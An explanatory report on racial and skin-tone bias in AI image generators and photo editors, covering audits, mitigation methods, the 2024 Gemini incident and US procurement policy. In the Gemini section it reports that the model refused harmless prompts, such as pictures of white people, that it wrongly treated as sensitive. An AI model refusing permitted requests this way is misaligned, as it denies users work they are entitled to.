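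All three models produced too few Black people. Imagen had the largest shortfall, producing only 172 people whom the classifier labelled Black. It fell short of the census figure for every prompt where the real Black share was above 5%. The people generated for the prompt "A person from Baltimore" were overwhelmingly white. Imagen and Flux produced too many white people. Stable Diffusion produced too few and often produced Asian people instead, including in its images of chief executives and actors.

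The classifier agreed with two human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with each other, except on Hispanic people. It labeled many faces Hispanic that the raters considered white, so the Hispanic results are unreliable.

The skin-tone results reveal something that the race counts miss. The team averaged the colour of all visible skin in each portrait. Among people whom the classifier labelled Black, the average lightness (L*) was 50.1 in Imagen's pictures, 48.0 in Flux's and 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's. Stable Diffusion's typical Black person was therefore about as dark as the darkest of Cook and colleagues' volunteers, while Imagen's was near the middle of the range for volunteers of all races. (The comparison is rough, because shadows also darken a picture and the volunteers' readings came from an instrument.)

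A company could therefore improve its race counts without showing the wide range of skin tones that real Black people have. It could add Black people with fairly light skin, or it could make nearly all of them extremely dark. Stable Diffusion had the most varied tones within racial groups, despite its dark average.

Imagen's few dark-skinned people also resembled one another. The team compared their faces with face recognition software, on a measure where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.41 among faces with an L* below 40 and 0.18 among those between 40 and 55. However, only 40 of Imagen's pictures were in the darker group, and some of the resemblance may come from shared prompts.

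The researchers also looked for colourism among the Black workers in Flux's pictures by comparing skin tone with the real median earnings for each job, and found no statistically significant relationship. Some of the lighter-skinned groups were in jobs stereotyped as female, such as nail technician and nursing assistant, which are not especially well paid.

### When the prompt mentions money or crime

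Mentioning income directly in the prompt has a much clearer effect. Maurya and colleagues asked three commercial models for ID-card portraits of people in 210 occupations, once from "a high income family" and once from "a low income family". They used two wordings for each, one with stricter instructions about the background, expression and make-up. GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model, rated the skin tone in the 2,515 usable pictures on the Monk scale, and the researchers counted shades 1 to 5 as light.

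| Model | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income | Average shade, high income | Average shade, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100% | 84% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 Image-mini | 98% | 60% | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 Image | 91% | 65% | 4.3 | 5.1 |

Every job appeared at both income levels, so the choice of jobs can't explain the gap. None of Gemini's portraits of people from high-income families showed skin darker than shade 5.

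The weak point is the rater, GPT-5 mini. Its average error on Schumann and colleagues' photographs was 0.9 shades, compared with 1.5 for 60 human volunteers. But it saw whole portraits, including the clothes and the room, so it could exaggerate the gap between income levels if it associates worn clothes with darker skin. The stricter wording, which asked for a plain background, reduced the gap only slightly, from 1.7 to 1.4 shades for Gemini, and chance could explain that reduction. Measuring the skin colour in the same pictures would help to show whether the rater exaggerated the gap.

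Older models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL Turbo and DALL-E 2, had similar associations. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the doctors and chief executives they generated had light skin, while prompts for low-status jobs produced more dark-skinned people. Prompts that didn't mention a job, such as "a smiling person", also produced mostly light-skinned people.

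Ding and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 with 40 social roles. For each role, they aligned many generated faces and took the median value of each pixel to make one composite portrait. The composites were darker for criminal roles, such as "a felon" and "a drug dealer", and for marginalised ones, and lighter for white-collar jobs. The type of role accounted for 59% of the variation in skin tone. Composites make the pattern easy to see, but they can overstate it. If 60 of 100 bankers have light skin and 40 have dark skin, the median pixel will usually come from a light-skinned face, so the composite won't show that 40 had dark skin.

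Viewers may not be suspicious enough of AI-generated pictures. Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, found that generated portraits of people in science and technology jobs showed almost only white men. In their experiment with 495 people, participants judged pictures of college students as less biased if they believed AI had made them. This effect did not appear for pictures of older people.

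### Why darker pictures were not fairer

Wilson and colleagues' test of three Stable Diffusion versions shows why a model that produces darker skin may not be an improvement, even if the usual fault is too much light skin. They used a published list of 93 stigmatised identities, including illnesses, disabilities, religions, ethnic groups, poverty and a criminal record. For each identity, and for a person with none specified, they made 50 pictures with versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL. Every prompt asked for daylight and a neutral background, to limit differences in lighting.

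Averaged over the stigmatised identities, skin in XL's images was 13.53% darker than in version 1.5's, with L* falling from 66.5 to 57.5. Most of the change had already happened in version 2.1, and skin in XL's images was only about 3.5% darker than in that version's. Skin in XL's images was also less red and more yellow. The table shows the average L* for some of the groups.

| Prompt | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
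|---|---|---|---|
| No stigma mentioned | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Disabilities | 69.7 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Ethnic groups | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| "Working class or poor" | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 |

The person with no stigma became darker too, by nearly as much as the overall average for the stigmatised groups, so XL's pictures didn't show a general link between dark skin and stigma. People with disabilities were slightly lighter than a person the prompt gave no details about. The darkening was greatest for particular groups, above all poor people, who were 20 units darker than that person.

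The range of tones also shrank. The average colour difference from the middle of each set of pictures fell from 8.0 units in version 1.5 to 4.8 in XL for the unspecified person, and from 8.2 to 4.6 for the stigmatised identities. The researchers cite evidence that people can barely distinguish facial skin tones less than 5 units apart. XL had largely replaced a varied set of mostly light faces with a uniform set of medium ones. The average was darker, but people with very light or very dark skin were less likely to see anyone who looked like them.

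Stable Diffusion XL depicted Black people with much darker skin than version 2.1 did. Their average L* fell from 45.9 to 32.7, close to the 31.5 that Mucher's team later measured in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The prompts were different, but the similar figures suggest that the newer model still tends to depict Black people with the darkest skin.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that the models followed the "one-drop rule", the American practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to their more marginalised group. They cite the multiracial people generated by versions 2.1 and XL, who had an L* of 60 or less, which they count as dark. This evidence is weak because the unspecified person also had an L* below 60 in both versions.

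Lighting may explain some of the general darkening. The prompts asked for daylight, but the versions may still have lit faces differently, and the researchers measured the pixels without correcting for light. Lighting would less easily explain the very dark skin of poor people, unless XL also tended to put them in shadow, which would itself be a stereotype.

### Prompts in other languages

If light-skinned defaults came only from English-language pictures and captions, models from elsewhere should have different defaults. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four Western and four Chinese models released between 2023 and 2025, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image. Each model generated 1,000 portraits of "a person" and 1,000 for each of six emotions, for a total of 56,000 faces.

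Most of the models produced too many white people compared with the world's population, and the Chinese models had broadly the same biases as the Western ones. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, a quarter of the share an unbiased generator would produce. Prompts for sad or frightened people produced more white, middle-aged men. The study sorted people into four racial groups and didn't measure skin tone.

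The researchers repeated the test on the Chinese models with prompts in Chinese and found the same patterns. Shared training material could explain this, since developers in both countries can collect pictures from the same international websites.

Changing the language of a prompt can still change the person in the picture. Holtermann and colleagues paired 171 national and cultural identities with the words "person", "woman" and "man", and had native speakers translate the English prompts into 13 languages. They gave all 14 versions to seven models, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3, FLUX.1-dev and the multilingual Kandinsky 3. Ideally, a request for a German woman should give similar results in English, Hindi and Korean.

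The researchers checked whether each picture looked more like the model's outputs for the identity in the prompt or its outputs for the prompt's language. In six of the seven models, the language strongly influenced the pictures for two to six languages. The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual model. The influence often introduced cultural stereotypes. It grew stronger in the later layers of the two text encoders the researchers examined, so at least part of it arises before the model starts generating the picture.

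This is compatible with the result from China. Wei and colleagues tested Chinese models in a language their developers had planned for, and asked only about broad racial groups. Several of Holtermann's models had learned mainly from English, and their pictures could also differ in clothes and surroundings. Neither team measured skin tone, so it is still unclear how much a prompt's language changes it. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* found that gender bias also differs between languages, so an audit in English can't replace audits in other languages. Maurya and colleagues, whose prompts were all in English, add that prompts in Hindi could bring in associations with caste.

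### Asking for a particular skin tone

Users can avoid the default by stating the skin tone they want. This also makes testing easier, because the tester can compare the picture with the request instead of needing a reference distribution. In *TrueSkin*, Lu tested three open models from 2023 and 2024 this way. He wrote each of his dataset's six skin tones into 100 prompts that varied the person's hair, clothes, surroundings and lighting. Each model produced two pictures per prompt, and human annotators judged the skin tone.

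SDXL produced the requested tone 61% of the time, Stable Diffusion 3 Large Turbo 58% and FLUX.1-dev 56%. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. These figures slightly understate the models' accuracy, because neighbouring classes such as "medium" and "light" have no sharp border. SDXL's errors were also smaller on average than those of the other two models.

The models made errors on different skin tones. SDXL often rendered dark skin as brown, Stable Diffusion 3 mixed up the middle tones, and FLUX had trouble with the lightest ones, producing pale skin in only 49 of the 200 pictures where the prompt asked for it. A tester who checked only whether a model could produce dark skin would have missed FLUX's problem.

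Other words in the prompt could override the requested skin tone. When a prompt for a pale woman also mentioned braided hair, FLUX tended to make her skin darker. When a prompt for pale skin mentioned snow or night, FLUX produced it in 33 of 40 pictures, compared with 16 of the other 160 (10%). The model had evidently learned to associate pale skin with cold, dark places and braids with darker skin.

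Lu then trained SDXL further on his dataset, and its success rate rose from 61% to 65%. The gain may have been small partly because the dataset's generated pictures came from FLUX, which has the same kind of associations between skin tone, hair and setting that the training was supposed to remove.

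## What happens when developers steer image generators towards diversity?

Developers who want an image generator to show a wider range of people can change the prompt, the generation process, the selection of finished pictures or the model's training. Changing the prompt takes the least work. The software might turn "a doctor" into "a Black doctor" for one picture and "an Asian doctor" for the next. This method can be used with any model, but its success depends on how well the model follows the added words. The models in Lu's test often failed to follow them. The added words can also conflict with the rest of the prompt.

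A developer can instead leave the prompt alone, generate extra pictures and show the user a varied selection. If 4% of the doctors a model draws have dark skin, it takes 25 pictures on average to get one who does. Selection can't help if the model almost never draws people from the missing group, as with Black people in the *Neutral Prompts* test of Gemini. The developer also needs software that judges skin tone reliably.

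A method called Fair Diffusion changes the picture while it forms. Nizam and Davis note that this requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial products don't have. In simplified form, the method adds a term to the usual guidance formula:

ε = ε₀ + w(ε₁ − ε₀) + v(ε₂ − ε₀)

Here ε₂ is the noise estimate for a feature the developer wants, such as dark skin, and v sets how strongly the model moves the picture towards it. A negative v moves the picture away from that feature.

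Retraining changes the defaults themselves. OpenAI reports in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* that models trained on its filtered set of pictures sometimes generated more men and fewer women. It corrected this by giving the rarer pictures more weight in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, filtering had changed the frequency of the words "woman" and "man" by 14% and 6%, and reweighting brought both within about 1% of their unfiltered levels. This corrected the imbalance introduced by the filter, but not any imbalance in the original collection.

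### Hidden words in DALL-E

In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a change intended to make the model's pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. That could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, and neither would show that the mix of people matched the world's population.

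OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level". Users who compared their results on Twitter suspected that the software was secretly adding words to their prompts. Max Woolf, who had started one of the discussions, said in NBC News' *No quick fix* that the rumoured method randomly added "male" or "female", or "Black", "Asian" or "Caucasian". A simple way to check for this is to enter an unfinished prompt, such as "a person holding a sign that says", because a word added at the end may appear on the sign.

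OpenAI's announcement fits the users' explanation. An earlier company post had described reweighting the training data, but reweighting can't be turned off only for prompts that mention race.

DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting was easier to inspect. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) compared users' prompts with the longer versions the system wrote. DALL-E 3 rewrote "a group of rich people" to describe "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tone. It made no such addition to "rich people", and those pictures showed little ethnic diversity.

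All 20 pictures generated for "a successful person" showed someone who looked white, male and young. None of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so those features must have come from the image model. The rewriting therefore left the model's default unchanged in these pictures of individuals.

### Gemini's German soldiers

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people in early February 2024, using a model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were posting plainly wrong results. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) describes images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white Founding Fathers of the United States. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) also reports Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Google suspended the feature on 22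 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

The next day, Google published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan said that Google had not wanted it to refuse pictures of any group, and that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

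This accounts for both kinds of complaint. It doesn't explain how the tuning worked, or why nobody at Google caught the problem by trying a few historical prompts before release. A test that only counted skin tones would have missed the problem, because a squad of German soldiers with varied skin tones would have scored well.

Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. The halt was temporary, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. By January 2026, *Neutral Prompts* could test pictures of people generated by a newer Gemini model, and almost all of the people looked white. The original problem was clearly still there, though this doesn't show that Google had abandoned its diversity tuning, because it had also changed the underlying model.

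### The couple Meta's tool would not show

Meta's image generation drew complaints both for adding diversity and for failing to produce it on request. Baum and Villasenor report that critics objected to the Imagine tool's racially diverse Founding Fathers. When Mia Sato, a writer at The Verge, asked a Meta generator for an Asian man with a white woman, it kept producing two Asian people. According to Creative Bloq, she tried "white woman" and "Caucasian woman", and asked for friends as well as couples. She came close only when she reversed the roles and asked for an Asian woman with a Caucasian husband, which produced a much older man with a young woman.

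Adding diversity words to prompts wouldn't fix this, because Sato had already stated each person's race. A learned association between Asian women and white men would explain her results better than a suggestion mentioned by Creative Bloq, that the tool gave the first keyword too much weight. Sato's reversed prompt also began with "Asian", yet it did produce a mixed couple. One journalist's attempts can't establish the cause, though, or show how often the tool failed.

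Sato also noticed that the "Asian women" were always young and consistently looked East Asian, with light skin. So the tool could follow a racial label and still leave out most of the skin tones that label covers.

### Who should appear?

Critics of these products disagree about what a generator should show when the prompt doesn't specify a person's appearance. The table shows how five possible targets would apply to three prompts.

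| Target | "a lawyer" | "a Viking" | "a person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Light, medium and dark skin equally often | The same mix, which is historically wrong | The same mix |
| Local population | The mix where the user lives | Today's local mix, which is irrelevant | The mix where the user lives |
| People in the role | In the US, about 5% Black | Mostly light-skinned Scandinavians | The world's population |
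| Historical accuracy | No answer without a date | Mostly light-skinned Scandinavians | No answer without a date |
| User's stated target | Whatever mix the user chooses | The same, including deliberate fantasy | Whatever mix the user chooses |

A developer needs no statistics to show every skin tone equally often, but the result depends on how the developer divides up skin tones. If the ten Monk shades appeared equally often, half of the people shown would have one of the five lightest, which are all paler than anyone Cook and colleagues measured.

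Matching the people in an image to the local population works best when the prompt names a place. Baum and Villasenor argue that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo need to show the people typical of each city. If the prompt is just "a lawyer", the system would have to guess the place from the user's location, which may be wrong if someone in Reykjavik is designing a poster for Lagos.

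Mucher and colleagues use the lawyer example to question whether image generators should aim for accuracy. They imagine a schoolgirl who asks for a lawyer six times, gets a white man each time and learns that lawyers don't look like her. But only 5% of American lawyers are Black, so a generator that matched this figure would still show no Black lawyer in six pictures about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Mucher and colleagues leave the choice to the institution using the tool, since one school may prefer local accuracy and another may want pupils to see a more equal future.

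None of the five targets works for all three prompts on its own, because most users state no target. Developers could sensibly follow the user's description first, then any place or period in the prompt, and use a published default for anything the prompt leaves open. Raghavan implies something similar but doesn't specify the default mix. For a product with users worldwide, the world's population is the easiest default to defend for "a person". Developers would still have to estimate its mix of skin tones, because population statistics usually record race or nationality instead.

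### Prompting towards a stated target

Nizam and Davis built a system that shows users the target mix and lets them choose it, for example equal shares or the mix found in US or global statistics. A language model, GPT-4o in their tests, looks up the racial mix for the role, lists its sources and gives a confidence score. The system then divides the pictures among separate prompts, such as "a doctor who is Asian". If a group's target share is 30% and the user wants 50 pictures, the system makes 15 with that group's prompt. When the language model finds no reliable figures, as with "a smiling person", the system defaults to equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types.

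The main test used 30 jobs and Realistic Vision 5.1, a model based on Stable Diffusion. For each job, the researchers made 50 pictures with the original prompt and 50 for each of three targets. When they gave every racial group an equal share, type II skin in high-status jobs fell from 69% of the pictures to 27%, while types V and VI rose from under 2% to 30%. In low-status jobs, type VI fell from 34% to 18%.

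To compare their system with earlier methods, they calculated the distance between the observed shares (pᵢ) and the target shares (qᵢ) of light, medium and dark skin:

error = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

A perfect match scores 0, and a set with only one of the three categories scores 0.67 against a target of equal shares.

| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
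| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| Nizam and Davis | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

(The first figure looks too low. The shares reported for those pictures imply an error of at least 0.22, which would make the improvement larger.)

EntiGen adds fixed phrases to the prompt, and ITI-GEN learns its additions from reference photographs. Both made the results worse than leaving the prompt unchanged. With EntiGen, between 77% and 93% of the people in the images had dark skin. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the models respond strongly to a request for dark skin and hardly at all to one for light skin. Fair Diffusion improved the mix of skin tones for high-status jobs but overshot for low-status ones, where the model already produced many dark-skinned people.

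The new system did well partly because it fixed the number of pictures for each group in advance. But a racial target doesn't guarantee a range of skin tones. In one deliberately extreme test, the target was 80% Black, or 40 of 50 pictures, and 43 pictures showed type VI skin, the darkest type. The other groups had ten pictures, so at least 33 of the 40 pictures of Black people showed type VI skin.

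All the generators in the study are old, and Nizam and Davis didn't check whether the added descriptions changed people's clothes, expressions or surroundings. The study measured skin tone with the typology angle, which depends on lighting. The language model's statistics could be wrong, but here the user can at least see the figures and sources behind the target. The researchers acknowledge that the same openness would let someone deliberately exclude a group.

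### The American order on "woke AI"

The Gemini pictures later became an argument in US policy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order on the AI that federal agencies buy. It criticises diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) for, among other things, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another is a model that refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. The order names no companies, but TechRepublic connects the historical pictures to Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

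The binding rules, however, cover only large language models, which the order defines as models that generate text. Agencies may buy only models developed to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The rules therefore don't cover stand-alone image generators, although two of the order's three examples involve images.

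The White House budget office extended the policy loosely to image tools. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) tells agencies buying them to use the office's guidance on documentation "where practicable". The guidance lets agencies ask for a model's hidden instructions, its content filters and the results of the vendor's bias tests. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and scrutinizes existing contracts only weakly.

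The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many federal purchases, made the policy's wording less political as it turned the policy into a contract clause. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* explains that the March 2026 draft named DEI as a forbidden dogma. The June draft no longer named DEI, but it required contractors to "ensure" compliance, while the March draft had required only commercial efforts.

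Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version of the policy drops most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately, and the government keeps the right to test models for bias and suspend their use. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause took effect on 19 October and covers products in which a language model is a material feature. It could therefore cover a chatbot that also makes pictures, but probably not a stand-alone image generator.

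The day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon issued its own contract templates. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon staff can adapt the wording to each purchase, but that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory.

Secretly adding "Black" or "Asian" to a prompt would fit badly with these principles if an agency applied them to pictures. A target that the user can see and change would fit much better. The accuracy requirement would also count against a default that shows almost only white people.

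### Could a government require a particular mix?

Mucher and colleagues argue that a US public body would face constitutional trouble if it required image generators to meet racial quotas. In its 2023 decision on Harvard's admissions, the Supreme Court called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional". Forcing a company to show a required racial mix could also count as compelled speech, because the company might not otherwise choose to express that message. Courts would uphold such a rule only if it were narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

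Mucher and colleagues consider it safer to measure and publish the mix. They point to a 2025 case in which a court declined to block a Texas requirement that platforms disclose how their algorithms work. But in a 2024 case, a court objected to a California law that made companies assess whether their content might harm children. Mucher and colleagues consider their audit permissible because it reports facts about a model's output without asking the vendor for an opinion. They add that courts accept racial classification when investigators use it to detect discrimination, as in fair housing tests, and that New York City already requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools.

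The objection based on racial balancing is weaker for pictures than for university places. Mucher and colleagues themselves say the constitutional harm comes from classifying real people to hand out benefits or burdens, and the skin tone of a generated lawyer doesn't affect anyone's university place. The compelled speech objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on classifying real people. But it applies only to governments, so companies such as OpenAI and Google can still choose a mix themselves. A school district choosing a product for its own classrooms may also have more freedom than a state regulating every product on sale.

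Disclosure isn't entirely neutral, either. Whether a model shows too few Black lawyers depends on whether its images are compared with the census, equal shares or the legal profession, and an official who chooses the comparison has already made part of the disputed judgement. A required report would be easier to defend if it gave the measured shares and let readers compare them with more than one reference.

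## Do AI photo editors keep a person's skin tone?

AI photo editors often lighten people's skin when users ask only for other changes, and they do this more often to people with darker skin. The main evidence is a 2026 audit of three editors. AI models did most of the scoring, and human raters saw much less lightening in the same pictures, so the evidence that editors lighten skin is stronger than the evidence for how much they lighten it.

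Editors are easier to test than image generators because the original photograph gives testers a correct skin tone to compare the output against. The test measures skin-tone fidelity, which is how closely the output keeps the person's skin tone. If a woman asks only for a smarter jacket and the lightness (L*) of her forehead rises from 40 to 50, the editor has made a mistake.

However, skin colour in a photo should sometimes change. If she asks the editor to move her from a dim kitchen to a sunny beach, her face should look brighter because more light falls on it. Some lightening can therefore be correct when the edit changes the lighting, but not when it only changes her jacket.

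### Why a new jacket can change a face

A simple tool for replacing backgrounds leaves the face's pixels unchanged, but many recent AI editors redraw the whole picture. In Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, for example, a vision-language model identifies what the photograph shows, and a second network compresses the photograph's shapes and colours into lists of numbers. The editor then starts from random noise and builds a new picture, guided by both results and the user's instruction. It redraws all of the skin, though the new face usually looks very similar to the old one.

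The instruction can therefore change a person's skin tone even if it doesn't mention skin. If most of the executives in the training pictures had light skin, the words "senior executive" may make the person's skin lighter than it is in the photograph. Image generators exaggerate the influence of the prompt, which would strengthen this effect.

Redrawing can also change a face in ways unrelated to race. Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off* describes a writer who asked only for a dog in her photograph and also got a different face. Developers could paste the original face back into the new picture. That would work for a new background but look wrong if the person had turned their head or the light now came from the other side.

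### An audit of 5,040 edits

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI photo editors change people's appearance in ways the user didn't request. They took 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection of faces labeled by race, gender and age. They used one portrait for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. All showed the face from the front in even light.

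The researchers wrote 20 instructions, none of which mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Ten asked for an occupation, such as a senior executive, a medical specialist or a cleaner. The other ten asked for a situation or condition, such as using a wheelchair, being 30 years older or standing where people hand out free meals. The researchers ran every portrait with every instruction through three editors that anyone can download: Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.2-dev from Black Forest Labs and Step1X-Edit from the Chinese company StepFun. This produced 5,040 pictures.

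Two vision-language models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, compared each edited picture with its source and scored the change in skin tone from 1 to 5. A score of 3 meant no change. A 2 meant slightly darker and a 4 slightly lighter, while 1 and 5 meant a change of at least two shades. (The scale doesn't define a shade.)

Seo and colleagues counted any score above 3 as lightening. By that measure, each editor lightened the skin in 62% to 71% of its pictures. The share was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. In one example, an editor told to show a Black woman in her thirties as a chief executive turned her deep brown skin medium tan and changed the texture of her hair.

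Most of the lightening was probably slight. The editors' average scores were between 3.5 and 3.7, close to what they would be if nearly all the lightened pictures had scored 4 and the rest 3.

Brighter surroundings may explain part of the lightening, including much of the lightening of white people's skin. They explain the gap between groups less well, because every group got the same instructions. Some of the gap could be because pale skin has less room to get lighter. The editors weren't simply pulling every face towards a medium tone, because then white people's skin would rarely have become lighter.

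The AI judges also scored changes in apparent race, from 1 (no change) to 5 (a complete change). The table shows the share of pictures that scored 3 or more, where 3 means some features had changed and the result was ambiguous.

| Person in the source portrait | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
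| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |

The editors almost always kept white people white, but the group they changed most often varied by editor. Qwen-Image-Edit changed Latino and Southeast Asian people more than twice as often as Black people, so dark skin can't be the whole explanation. Seo and colleagues say that finding the cause would require experiments that vary the training data and how the models generate pictures.

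An editor can also keep a person's skin tone by making little or no change to the picture. Step1X-Edit ignored or barely carried out 21.6% of the instructions, compared with 6.2% for FLUX.2-dev and 3.0% for Qwen-Image-Edit. If the skin tone stayed the same in those pictures, Step1X-Edit's other pictures had an average skin-tone score of about 3.65, compared with the 3.51 reported for all of its pictures. That is close to FLUX.2-dev's 3.70, the highest of the three.

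### What human raters saw

Seo and colleagues also paid 30 people to score a sample of the pictures on the same scales, with three people rating each picture. The table compares the average skin-tone scores for the 500 pictures from the main test that both people and AI models scored.

| Editor | AI judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.46 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.59 | 3.19 |

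The human scores also differed significantly between racial groups, and between white people and everyone else. But on average, the human raters saw only about a third as much lightening as the AI judges reported.

Two features of the scoring may have inflated the AI judges' figures. When the two models differed by one point, the researchers averaged the scores and rounded halves up. A 3 and a 4 became a 4, which counted as lightening, while a 2 and a 3 became a 3, which counted as no change. This rule raised the share of pictures counted as lightened, though it applied to every group. The researchers also gave the AI judges the race of the person in each source portrait, which could have biased them toward reporting lightening for Black people.

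Human raters are also biased. Cook and colleagues found that people see a Black face as darker than a white face with the same measured lightness, so an edit that narrowed someone's nose could make their skin seem lighter without changing its colour. Seo and colleagues recommend measuring skin colour directly in future work, which would show whether the edits lightened the skin in these pictures.

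The sample was also small, with only 12 portraits per racial group. Each portrait supplied 60 of its group's 720 edited pictures, so one unusual photograph could noticeably change the group's result. All three editors lightened skin, so a fault in one model is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers didn't test commercial editors, which may behave differently.

### Describing the face in the instruction

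Seo and colleagues tried a fix that requires no retraining. They used Gemini to describe seven visible features of each source portrait: skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and anything distinctive, such as glasses. They then put the description before the editing instruction. One description began "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". The descriptions left out labels such as "Black", which might have introduced stereotypes.

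The researchers repeated 500 edits this way but reported the effect by race only for FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed people most. It accounted for about 167 of the edits, or about 24 per racial group. The average skin-tone score fell by 0.72 points for Black people, 0.68 for Indian people and 0.03 for white people. The average drop across all seven groups would remove about 70% of the lightening in the AI judges' scores for FLUX.2-dev's part of the sample.

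The paper's figures for apparent race can't be right. They show an average fall of 0.87 points across the groups, but FLUX.2-dev's average score started at 1.62 and the lowest possible score is 1, so it could have fallen by 0.62 at most. The figures for changes in gender have the same problem. The skin-tone figures are at least possible, but errors this large in the same set of results are a reason to wait for a repeat of the test.

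The repair also lowered scores for carrying out the instruction by an average of 0.43 points, so part of the improvement may have come from editors changing less of the picture. And if users have to write the description themselves, people with darker skin have to do extra work to get what white users get automatically. A company could add the description for them, but its software would first have to recognise their skin tone correctly, and the models in Lu's test often failed at that. Seo and colleagues conclude that editors should keep a person's appearance unless the user asks to change it.

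### One headshot and a roll of the dice

The problem became widely known after Rona Wang, a recent MIT graduate, gave a selfie to the image tool Playground AI in July 2023 and asked for "a professional LinkedIn profile photo". The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more 'professional.'* (2023) reports that the result was nearly identical to her selfie, but gave Wang, who is Asian American, lighter skin and blue eyes.

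Playground AI's founder, Suhail Doshi, told her that the company was "quite displeased with this" and hoped to solve it. When the newspaper sent him questions, he asked in reply whether he should conclude that a die was biased towards 1 if he rolled it once and got a 1.

Doshi had a point about bias, because one picture can't show whether a tool makes Asian people look white more often than it makes white people look Asian. Wang herself said that the picture might be a random blip. But giving her blue eyes was an error, which a roll of a die can't be, so one picture was enough to show that the tool had failed her. Doshi acknowledged this when he wrote that it "definitely can't preserve identity of a face".

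An editor has to be tested many times to show whether such errors lean in one direction. In *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*, Luu complains that even the largest technology companies regularly release models without the most basic checks of this kind. Seo and colleagues ran many edits on three newer editors and found that the editors' errors leaned towards lighter skin.

### Rich and poor versions of one face

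Jochem Gietema, a machine learning scientist, tested Apple's Image Playground by giving it a photograph of his own face and changing only the prompt. According to iDownloadBlog's *Image Playground exhibits racial biases when generating AI images from prompts*, published in February 2025, words such as "affluent" and "successful" gave him lighter skin, and words such as "poor" and "needy" gave him darker skin. Prompts about sports, jobs, music and clothes also changed his appearance.

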